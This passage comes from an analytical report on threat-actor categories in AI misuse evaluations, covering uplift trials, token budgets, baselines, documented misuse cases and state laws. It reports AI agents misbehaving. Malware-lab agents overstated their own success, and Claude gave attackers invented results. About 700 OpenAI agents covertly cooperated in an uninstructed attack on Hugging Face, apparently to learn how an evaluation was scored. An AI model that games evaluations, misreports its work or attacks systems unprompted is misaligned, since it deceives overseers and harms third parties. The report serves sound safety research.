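The best argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows which categories are right, and legislatures are slow to correct mistakes. Anthropic changed its description of a well-resourced team twice in about a year. If that description had been in a statute, each change would have needed a vote. Details in the AI Act can also date quickly. Under the Act, models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose systemic risk, but the drafters of the safety chapter warned, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that this threshold might soon stop working as intended.

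An official category of threat actor could also spread one mistake to the whole industry. If California had told every developer to plan against a lone novice, developers would have had less reason to study organised groups. When developers choose which actors to plan against, some may notice a danger that others missed.

A bill that prescribed which attackers to plan for might well have failed for political reasons, leaving California with no published frameworks to compare. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the California State Assembly's committee analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

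In SB 53's findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but it standardised only the topics that a framework must cover. Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose information and the public judges it. But investors can compare two companies' profits only if both follow similar accounting rules, and AI developers have no such rules for describing a novice.

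This flexibility may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It would be much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to test its model with computer science students for three months than to prove that it failed to consider a "low-skilled actor", so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend the vaguer wording.

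The objections seem stronger against letting developers keep their assumptions vague than against letting them choose those assumptions. A regulator could require every framework to state the assumed actor's training, money, time and access to equipment, but let the developer decide how much of each to assume. Companies could still revise their profiles, and outsiders could see when two companies were planning for different kinds of actor. New York's office could probably require this without a new law, since it can already consider further publication requirements that promote safety and transparency.

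## How much does an evaluation's result depend on the actor assumed?

The two companies in the example above reached opposite decisions about equally capable models because they recruited different people for their tests. Real evaluators also assume a particular actor, often without writing it down, when they decide who will use the model, for how long, how many attempts to allow and what to compare the result with.

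### Three kinds of test

Zhang sorts misuse evaluations into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and uplift trials.

In an automated assessment, the model answers a fixed set of questions or completes a task on a computer. No human user takes part, but the wording of the questions still reflects who wrote them. PhD-level virologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories, so a high score shows what a model can do for someone who describes a problem as a virologist would and knows what to do with the answer. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also found that many benchmark tasks have become too easy to be informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

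In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, so the assumed actor knows as much as they do. The specialists may find a model only moderately useful and overlook how much it would help a beginner. In an uplift trial, the participants stand in for the actor, and the result applies to people like them.

RAND's *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026) warns that the meaning of an evaluation depends on design choices that are often implicit or poorly documented. In Zhang's summary of RAND's lesson, even small differences in participants' expertise, resources and constraints can greatly and unexpectedly affect performance.

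### Novices at a computer

The clearest evidence that models help novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. (A different Zhang wrote the taxonomy.) The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and most of them did a single coding task.

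The control participants could use the internet but not AI. The others could consult several leading models of the time and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex of the eight sets of tasks.

Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The study's headline figure is that novices became 4.16 times more accurate, but this appears to be an odds ratio, since the confidence interval given with it (2.63 to 6.87) is for odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts with only the internet scored 22%.

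Participants showed no gain on one set of tasks, a long virology exercise in which they scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the paper the exercise was based on, which probably removed most of the work a model could have saved them. Someone who already has the right paper may therefore gain much less from AI than someone who has to find it.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, a model by itself scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Someone who knew as little biology but was better at elicitation could presumably have closed much of that gap.

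### Novices in a laboratory

A trial with physical laboratory work had a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. None had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use frontier models with their safety classifiers switched off.

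Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

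So few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

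The result surprised most specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction), according to lessons from someone who helped run the trial (METR, 2026). Several lowered their estimates of the risk.

The two studies' results are compatible. They used models of roughly the same generation, but one measured correct answers and the other measured whether participants produced working cells, DNA and virus. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that video conveys manual technique better than text. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

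An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared novices with and without AI. It showed a trend in favour of AI, but with ten participants it was too small to be conclusive.

### Novices writing plans

Planning an attack requires less manual skill than laboratory work but more judgement than answering questions. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study for Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues tested attack planning with 527 participants. For most domains, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the field. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

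An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who planned from scratch and for people who revised an existing plan. Only the radiological domain met the team's criteria. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the team retested it. Yet experts had rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four domains, from 19% of the sample in biology to 69% in chemistry. Expert-level advice evidently did not always lead to a much better plan.

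Gupta and colleagues excluded medium- and high-skilled people partly because their existing ability would inflate the measured effect. This reasoning is hard to follow, because an equally skilled control group would cancel out that ability, and a high starting point would leave less room for improvement. Their other reason is better, since most safety frameworks focus on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. But several frameworks also have thresholds for experts, and this study can't be used to assess those.

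Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, describes a much smaller trial. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

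The hypothetical biologist, who has a degree and two years of routine laboratory work, would probably not have qualified for any of these four trials.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Would the biologist qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and coding | 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments | Internet without AI | Probably not |
| Laboratory work | 153 people with at most two weeks' practice in the main techniques | Internet without AI | Almost certainly not |
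| Attack plans | 527 people with little training in the relevant science | Search engine without AI | Not for the biological plans |
| Laboratory plan | 20 people without a scientific education | Another AI model | No |

The trials leave out the kind of person several companies' thresholds describe, which is a serious gap. This person knows enough to follow technical instructions and notice some mistakes, but not enough to manage alone. The trials also leave out state programmes and teams with doctorates.

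### How many attempts can the actor afford?

A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only about a 23% chance in five. A developer that reports either figure is therefore making an assumption about how many attempts the actor has the time and money to make.

A hundred attempts may cost little. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at its cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A hundred average attempts would cost about $1,000, the whole budget of the hobbyist hackers on RAND's lowest level. A hundred attempts at $60 each would still fit within the budget of the second level.

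Models also do better when given longer attempts. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling.

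An unskilled actor can get better performance from a model by paying for more tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator". An evaluation with a low token budget can also miss an ability completely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the model could not help anyone do this.

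#### Two assumptions behind the 99%

The calculation for 100 attempts assumes that they are independent. An average of 5% could instead mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. In that case, 100 attempts at one of the unsolved tasks would all fail.

It also assumes that the actor can recognise success. In a cyberattack this is often easy, since the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. In biology it can be very hard. Suppose a model writes 100 laboratory protocols, of which five would work. Someone who cannot tell them apart, and has the time and materials to try three, has a 14% chance of trying at least one that works. A trained person who can discard 76 of the 95 bad ones by reading them would choose three from the remaining 24, and would have a 52% chance with the same model, token budget and amount of laboratory work.

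AISI's results fit this reasoning. Extra computing power helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, but soon stopped helping on a set of healthcare questions. Counting a task as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds is therefore realistic for much cyber misuse. For biology, evaluators should also ask how many results the actor could test, which depends on expertise, materials and time.

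### Why not simply assume the strongest adversary?

If results depend so much on the actor, evaluators could set aside categories of actor and plan for the most capable attacker imaginable. OpenAI's aim of approximating the high end of elicitation tends toward this approach, and Anthropic's April 2026 policy, as Zhang quotes it, refers to the "strongest and most plausible threat actors".

This approach can let the developer skip many other tests, because if excellent specialists with plenty of time, money and access to a model without safeguards cannot get useful help from it, weaker actors probably can't either. That is particularly valuable before an open-weight release. But no company can recruit testers who match an operation at RAND's highest level.

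A more basic problem is that an evaluation that assumes the strongest adversary measures how much someone could achieve with the model, rather than how much the model adds. In the example of the two companies, the teams with PhDs achieved more with the model than the biology graduates did, but gained much less from it.

It is an open question whether experts gain the least from a model's help. They already know more, but Hong and colleagues note that they can also ask better questions and catch a model's mistakes. Gupta and colleagues list two trials from 2024 that included experts, and neither found a significant uplift. Those trials used models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* urges researchers to start piloting designs for measuring expert uplift now.

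How much the assumed actor affects the result depends partly on the tasks. Experts who already succeed 80% of the time can improve by at most 20 percentage points. To find out whether a model helps them, evaluators need tasks that experts usually fail, such as developing something new, but they would learn little from giving those tasks to novices.

Assuming the strongest adversary works better for some attributes than for others. Evaluators can reasonably assume excellent elicitation, because good techniques spread quickly and better products make them less necessary. The assumption works less well for existing expertise, because the actor who gains most may be someone who is very good at using AI but knows little biology, and who is therefore neither the strongest nor the weakest adversary.

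### Fixed and moving baselines

The trials differ in their baselines, as the companies' frameworks do. Most control participants could use the internet but not AI, which is a fixed baseline. Reflection AI judged Beam by whether it added risk beyond comparable open-weight models, which is a moving baseline.

One of Reflection's own tests shows how much this matters. Beam correctly answered 61% of questions about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts had selected for their potential use in weapons. That was 30 points above the reference score for human experts, 31%, but 0.3 points above the second-best of the 13 open-weight models compared. Using the moving baseline and its other evidence, Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for no material change.

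Both baselines are reasonable. A moving baseline shows whether a release would make matters worse than they already are, while a fixed one shows how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do. But results obtained with different baselines are not directly comparable. Amazon's radiological result might have disappeared if the control group had used a good open-weight model, and a search-engine control group might have revealed some uplift from Beam. The two studies therefore do not show which model adds more risk.

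Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, this moving baseline can only rise. After one careless release, every later model of similar ability looks harmless by this method. The method also works only if someone has measured how much the comparison model itself helps. Reflection's trial had no group without AI, so it could show how Beam compared with Kimi K3, but not how much either model helped. The many zeros are somewhat informative, because a participant who scored zero with a model cannot have gained anything from it. But the trial does not show what the participant who scored 56 points would have scored with a search engine instead.

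A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because a group without AI tools will resemble real attackers less each year. To create such a group, Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on participants' devices and network.

The obvious solution is to use three groups: one without AI, one with the best existing open-weight model and one with the new model. This costs more, but companies that agreed on the tasks could share the results of the first two groups. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about uplift trials, lists standardised task libraries among the emerging solutions. The laboratory trial has already provided a useful starting point by measuring how well novices do on their own, which people had disagreed about strongly, according to METR's author.

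### Which actors can developers rule out?

Developers often summarise their evaluations by saying they can or cannot "rule out" a dangerous capability. Such a statement is less informative the more vaguely it describes the assumed actor.

According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It had evaluated the model extensively, and it warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Anthropic's threshold no longer mentions states, so a later rule-out would concern actors other than state programs.

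In November, Reflection concluded from its trial that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 offers material biological uplift to novices. That conclusion covers people without a scientific education who have five hours to work on one virus. It doesn't cover biologists, let alone the state programmes that Anthropic was worried about. Amazon's retest likewise covers people with little training, and only at the planning stage. By contrast, when OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cyber level, it confirmed an ability without specifying who could use it.

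Even for novices, a small trial cannot rule out a substantial success rate. If none of ten participants succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). To lower that limit below 1%, a developer would need about 300 participants and no successes. Even 1% may be too high if thousands of people are likely to try. Reflection acknowledged that its sample was small and treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several, but its conclusion about novices is firmer than a trial of 20 people can support.

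Ruling out that a model would help states is harder for a different reason, since no developer can recruit a state weapons programme as a test group. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, making the general point to a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### From ability to attacks

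Even a perfect measurement of uplift doesn't show whether anyone wants to use the model that way. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that evaluators too often treat success on a cyber task as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment should also estimate how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new and how many more people can now carry it out.

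Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, is their main example. Language models can write convincing emails very cheaply, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. Another organisation recorded a sharp drop that year, after a provider of free web domains closed. This suggests that the difficulty of writing emails was not what limited phishing. Some scammers may not want a convincing email, because an obviously suspicious one attracts only the most gullible victims. A test of fluent writing would then measure the wrong ability for those scammers.

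The argument is sound, but the evidence is old. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also considered people who ask a chatbot for help with an attack and judged the risk to be moderate, but they did so in January 2025, long before a model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided. They acknowledge that slow adoption might explain the phishing figures, and a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attackers will never use an ability.

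Evaluators can include at least part of what is missing by measuring cost per success, as Irregular proposes. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per attempt and a 5% success rate, one success costs $200. A criminal group that now pays a specialist $5,000 for the same work has a strong reason to switch to the model, but a group that already gets it done for $50 does not, even if the model scores highly.

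## Do recorded cases of misuse fit the categories?

Most recorded cases fit the categories based on identity, since investigators can often tell whether an attacker wanted money or worked for a state. Categories based on skill are harder to apply, because investigators see only what a person and a model achieved together.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) gives two examples of attackers who used AI. Both come from industry reports, which contain much more detail about the attackers.

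### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, someone broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. GAO's summary mentions only "several devices". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, investigated. Its report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the campaign to a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money.

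The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which supplied attack plans, commands and a large collection of scripts. AWS would normally expect so much custom software to come from a well-resourced team. The firewalls were vulnerable before AI was involved, because their login pages were exposed to the internet and their owners relied on weak passwords without multi-factor authentication.

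The attacker went on to copy complete databases of login details from several organisations. Attempts at anything more difficult mostly failed. The attacker could not work out why an attack had gone wrong, or improvise when a network differed from the plan, and moved on to easier targets. In NIST's terms, the model provided a lot of automation but little attainment.

The attacker's identity is easy to classify in STIX, as an "independent" "criminal", but their capability level is harder to classify. AWS rates the attacker's technical ability without AI as low to medium. One person working for several weeks would fit OC2 on RAND's scale, but the amount of software and the number of victims look more like OC3. AWS doesn't estimate the attacker's budget.

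AWS does not name the attacker and calls the financial motive "suspected". But it knows the attacker's methods unusually well, because the attacker left plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a public server. A more careful attacker would have left much less to study, so the best-documented cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

AWS also believes that a campaign of this size would previously have required a significantly larger and more skilled team. This is plausible for the software, but it is a judgement, and nobody knows how many of the 600 firewalls the same person could have entered with older scanning tools.

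### A malware laboratory that people ran

GAO's other example, from June 2026, is a laboratory for testing whether malicious code could get past security products. The security company Sophos discovered it when one of the attacker's test machines set off alerts. According to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, the attacker assigned different jobs to several AI agents, including one that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agents read published security research, helped write code, tested it and reported the results. The laboratory produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques.

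Sophos concluded that people drove the work and reviewed the results, while AI mainly coordinated tasks and supported experiments, although a reader of GAO's short summary could easily conclude that the agents did nearly everything. The agents at first reported many failures and later almost universal success, but Sophos found that the laboratory's own records did not necessarily support the reported success. Sophos makes one of the products that the attacker was trying to defeat, so it has an interest in doubting that success. Even so, the agents' reports on their own work are poor evidence of what the attacker could do.

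The STIX role of "malware author" fits this case well. Sophos linked the laboratory to known ransomware and data theft operations, which makes its aim fairly clear. Sophos is withholding the group's name during active investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), so outsiders can't check the link.

Sophos does not report the attacker's budget, working time or skill level. The laboratory is no longer good evidence of skill, because one of the agents' jobs was to set up virtual machines. A few years ago it would have been, since a beginner could hardly have set up several virtual machines for controlled tests.

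### A state-sponsored group that delegated most of the work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the intrusion work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

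Anthropic attributed the operation to the group with "high confidence", but several analysts cautioned that the company had not released the technical evidence others would need to verify this, according to The Express Tribune. Claude sometimes gave the attackers inaccurate or invented results, which may have limited the damage.

If the attribution is right, "nation state" and "spy" both describe the group accurately. Its resources are less clear. RAND's example of an operation at OC4, the natural level to assume for a state-sponsored group, has 100 people. If a model does 80–90% of the work, 10 to 20 people might manage an operation that once needed 100. This estimate is rough, because a share of the steps is not the same as a share of the labour, and somebody has to catch the model's mistakes. Even so, it shows that the number of people is becoming a poor guide to what an operation can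 achieve.

### What else developers have recorded

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and individuals with political motives. All three fit the groups in NIST's cyber appendix. The Chinese undergraduates who ran what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry" are less typical. Their case makes Magic's imagined attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate, seem more plausible, although making tools for attacks falls far short of breaking critical infrastructure.

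Many other cases are ordinary crime. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported on a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment-card data and services that create false identities. The people behind them are easy to classify as criminals, but most safety frameworks have no capability threshold that their activities would cross.

The developers' records are also incomplete and may leave out attackers in the top tiers. A company can see misuse only of its own models, and sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid monitoring, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The firm also reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data (about 560) used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% (about 54) used it to move around inside networks they had already entered. The difference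 could mean that models are less useful for the later stages of an attack, or that the people who reach those stages use something else.

The recorded cases also rarely involve the strongest models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the September report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Only one case in the report involved a model of Anthropic's Fable or Mythos class, and it concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

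### When the model supplies the skill

A skill tier assigned in advance describes what a person can do without the model, so it may be wrong once they have the model, perhaps for only some abilities. A defender who had read that the FortiGate attacker had "low-to-medium" ability would not have expected 600 break-ins. The number of break-ins alone might have led a defender to expect an expert, but the attacker gave up at the first serious obstacle.

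Replacing the old tier with a higher one would not solve this. It would cause the same double counting as the STIX skill levels, and the tier would need revising whenever a better model came out.

The remedy is to record what the actor can do without the model and with it, separately for each ability. AWS's findings are detailed enough to fill in most of such a record for the FortiGate attacker:

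| Ability | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Automates routine tasks but struggles with custom tools | Produces many custom scripts, which fail in unusual conditions |
| Planning | Not known | Has step-by-step plans with time estimates |
| Solving unexpected problems | Struggles | Still struggles |
| Reach | Not known, but probably much smaller | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries |

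Evaluators need the middle column to choose participants for an uplift study, while defenders need the last column because they face a person who is using the model. The difference between these two columns is the uplift, which was large for writing software and apparently close to zero for solving unexpected problems.

In its September report, Anthropic similarly defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. The FortiGate attacker gained a great deal of scale but little depth. The malware laboratory gained speed, on reasonable evidence, but the only evidence that it gained depth is the agents' doubtful reports.

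The last column has to give the model and the date. In early 2026, the FortiGate attacker, using the commercial models then available, could not get past well-protected systems. By September, OpenAI's Astra had reached the "critical" cyber level. The same attacker might do far better with Astra, even without any new skills.

The middle column is harder to fill in, and better models will make it harder still. AWS could judge the attacker's own ability partly because the attacker got stuck on problems the model couldn't solve. If a future model solves those problems too, a beginner and an expert may leave the same traces. Investigators would then need other evidence, such as what the person did before the model was available. GAO's experts noted that no evaluation criteria for the offensive capabilities of generative AI are widely accepted, so two investigators could fill in the last column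 differently even if they agreed on the facts.

The FortiGate case is evidence that skill still matters, at least with the models of early 2026, which is a reason to keep it in the categories. CyberScoop comes close to the opposite conclusion in its summary of Anthropic's September findings, reporting that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. Skill also matters when a developer closes an attacker's account. An expert can carry on, but an attacker who depends on the model loses most of the ability in the last column unless they can switch to another provider or an open-weight model.

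### Attacks with ordinary weapons

Most safety frameworks cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks but not bombs and guns. But GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 each of the four most used AI platforms gave investigators feasible information for a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid.

People who would use such help fit easily into the existing types of threat actor, but no existing category covers the capability itself. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who told her that they had begun using AI years earlier. The group has used it in combat and in daily operations. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports that police in Montreal allege that a teenager they arrested in late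 August used AI while potentially planning a school attack. Boko Haram would count as an organised violent group and the teenager as a lone individual.

One reason for leaving it out is that people carried out bombings long before AI, so AI may add little to the risk. A viable plan does not by itself show uplift. Another reason is that a single conventional attack is likely to kill fewer people than a successful biological one.

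Frequency could outweigh both points, since misuse risk includes how likely the harm is. Far more people can get a gun than a dangerous pathogen, so an AI that helps with planning might remove one of the few obstacles they still face. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN threats. That may go too far for companies trying to prevent the worst catastrophes, but having no category for conventional threats is hard to defend.

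The state laws have a similar gap. If a group used an AI model to plan a bombing that killed 60 people, the number of deaths would exceed the threshold in California's SB 53. But the model would not have helped with a CBRN weapon, acted without human oversight or escaped anyone's control, so on a plain reading this would not be a catastrophic risk under the law.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

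In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No malicious person had directed them to do it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents communicated and collaborated beforehand. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents took part, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored.

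In this case, the capability is on every list, but there is no threat actor. The engineers who started the evaluation do not qualify as one because they did not intend the attack. The nearest STIX type, "unknown", does not fit either, because investigators know exactly whose agents were involved.

The US agencies NIST, NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) have since given such events their own category. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it, so an action counts as instructed if the agent was following hidden instructions planted by an outsider.

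Whether an incident is misuse or a control incident depends on who directed it, not on how much of the work the model did. Claude carried out most of GTG-1002's operation, but it was misuse because the group chose to spy. An agent that breaks into a single computer on its own initiative causes a control incident if the action is significant. Either may also be a cybersecurity incident for the victim, because that term describes what happened to the victim's systems, not where the attack came from.

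Cases in between are less clear. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to make money by extortion, and the agent chooses a hospital as its victim. It seems right to call this misuse, because the criminal asked for the crime. If the criminal had ordered the agent to leave hospitals alone, the same attack would arguably be a control incident as well, and developers could record it under both labels.

An intrusion may look the same to its victim whether or not anyone ordered it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, explains why the Diamond Model works poorly when the adversary is an AI agent. Investigators usually map an adversary's contacts and infer intent from ideology or motive. An agent has no human network, although the identity of its developer is a partial substitute, and its aims depend on training that outsiders may not be able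 to see. It could also finish in hours work that takes people weeks.

A company with records of its agents' activity can often find out whether anyone told an agent to do what it did, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such records when an agent runs on that model on a private server.

### Predicting the first major attack

The categories will also affect how people interpret future attacks. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI to cause cyber, biological or chemical harm.

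Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained part of the reasoning in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A "major" attack causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which matches the thresholds in some frontier AI laws. Casper expects it to involve biology, chemistry or cyber, and expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private).

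These two expectations concern the means of attack and would be compatible with a lone novice, an organised group or a state-backed team. The evidence on conventional weapons gives reason to doubt the expectation about the domain. Casper supports it partly by pointing out that companies and government institutes mainly worry about cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but they might be worrying about the wrong domains. Because the paper's predictions cover only those three, a bombing that killed 60 people would not refute them, even if AI had helped to plan it.

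The expectation about the model could also be hard to refute because, if a closed-weight model helped attackers, many people would conclude from that alone that its safeguards were poor. For a fair test, someone would have to rate the leading models' safeguards before any attack.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, predicts a more gradual change, in which the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses. The two forecasts are compatible, since a gradual trend can still include one very large attack. But if terrorists already use AI for translation, recruitment and planning, people may disagree about which attack was the first that AI "enabled". To settle that, investigators would have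 to establish what the attackers could have done without it.

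## Why is there no shared taxonomy yet?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites several of the many existing taxonomies of AI risk. But developers, evaluators and governments have no common set of categories for misuse. The review calls frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

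Some of the causes have to do with the models and the attacks, and others with who has the relevant knowledge and how much of it they can safely share. NIST acknowledged most of these causes in the seven "key challenges" it listed in each of its drafts.

### Models have no fixed list of uses

The first challenge in both of NIST's lists is that the models are general purpose. In 2024 NIST noted that people can apply a model in domains its developer never considered, which makes misuse hard to anticipate. In 2025 it added that others can also build the model into systems the developer never considered.

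This is a good reason to distrust any list of uses that looks complete, but a weaker reason for having no taxonomy. Criminal law classifies offences without listing every tool an offender might use, and a misuse taxonomy could likewise classify harms without trying to list every use.

Generality is a bigger problem for schemes that put a whole system into one category. The same model can tutor schoolchildren, write software and answer questions about virology, so a regulator who files it under education will miss most of the danger. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may also game such schemes to get lighter rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended separating predictable risks, such as those of drug development, from context-dependent ones, such as those of chatbots. That separation works for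 single-purpose tools but not for a general-purpose chatbot, which a chemist can use for drug development.

### Results on one task say little about another

A category is most useful when evaluators can test one task in it and learn something about the rest. NIST warned in both drafts that performance on one task may be poor evidence about another, even when the two look related. For example, a model that troubleshoots experiments well might guide someone poorly through specialised biological software, although NIST's table puts both tasks under laboratory assistance.

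A measurement may also lose its meaning when the model becomes part of a product. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society made this point in a joint comment on the first draft, using the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy might be a reasonable sign of manipulative ability in a model that people consult about politics, but it is hardly relevant to an app that sets reminders.

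NIST's example of a misleading result is a low-cost benchmark that suggests a danger which more realistic tests do not confirm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) pointed out that easy tests with poor elicitation can also make a capable model look harmless. A model that cannot exploit one class of software flaws may still exploit another, especially if the attacker gives it the right documentation. NIST kept its one-sided example in 2025, but in the chemical and biological appendix it warned developers against wrongly concluding that a model lacks a concerning capability.

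This cause is scientific. Even if everyone agreed on what "laboratory assistance" covers, a good score on one task in the category would still be weak evidence of how well a model would do on the others.

### Attacks are rare in biology and varied in cyber

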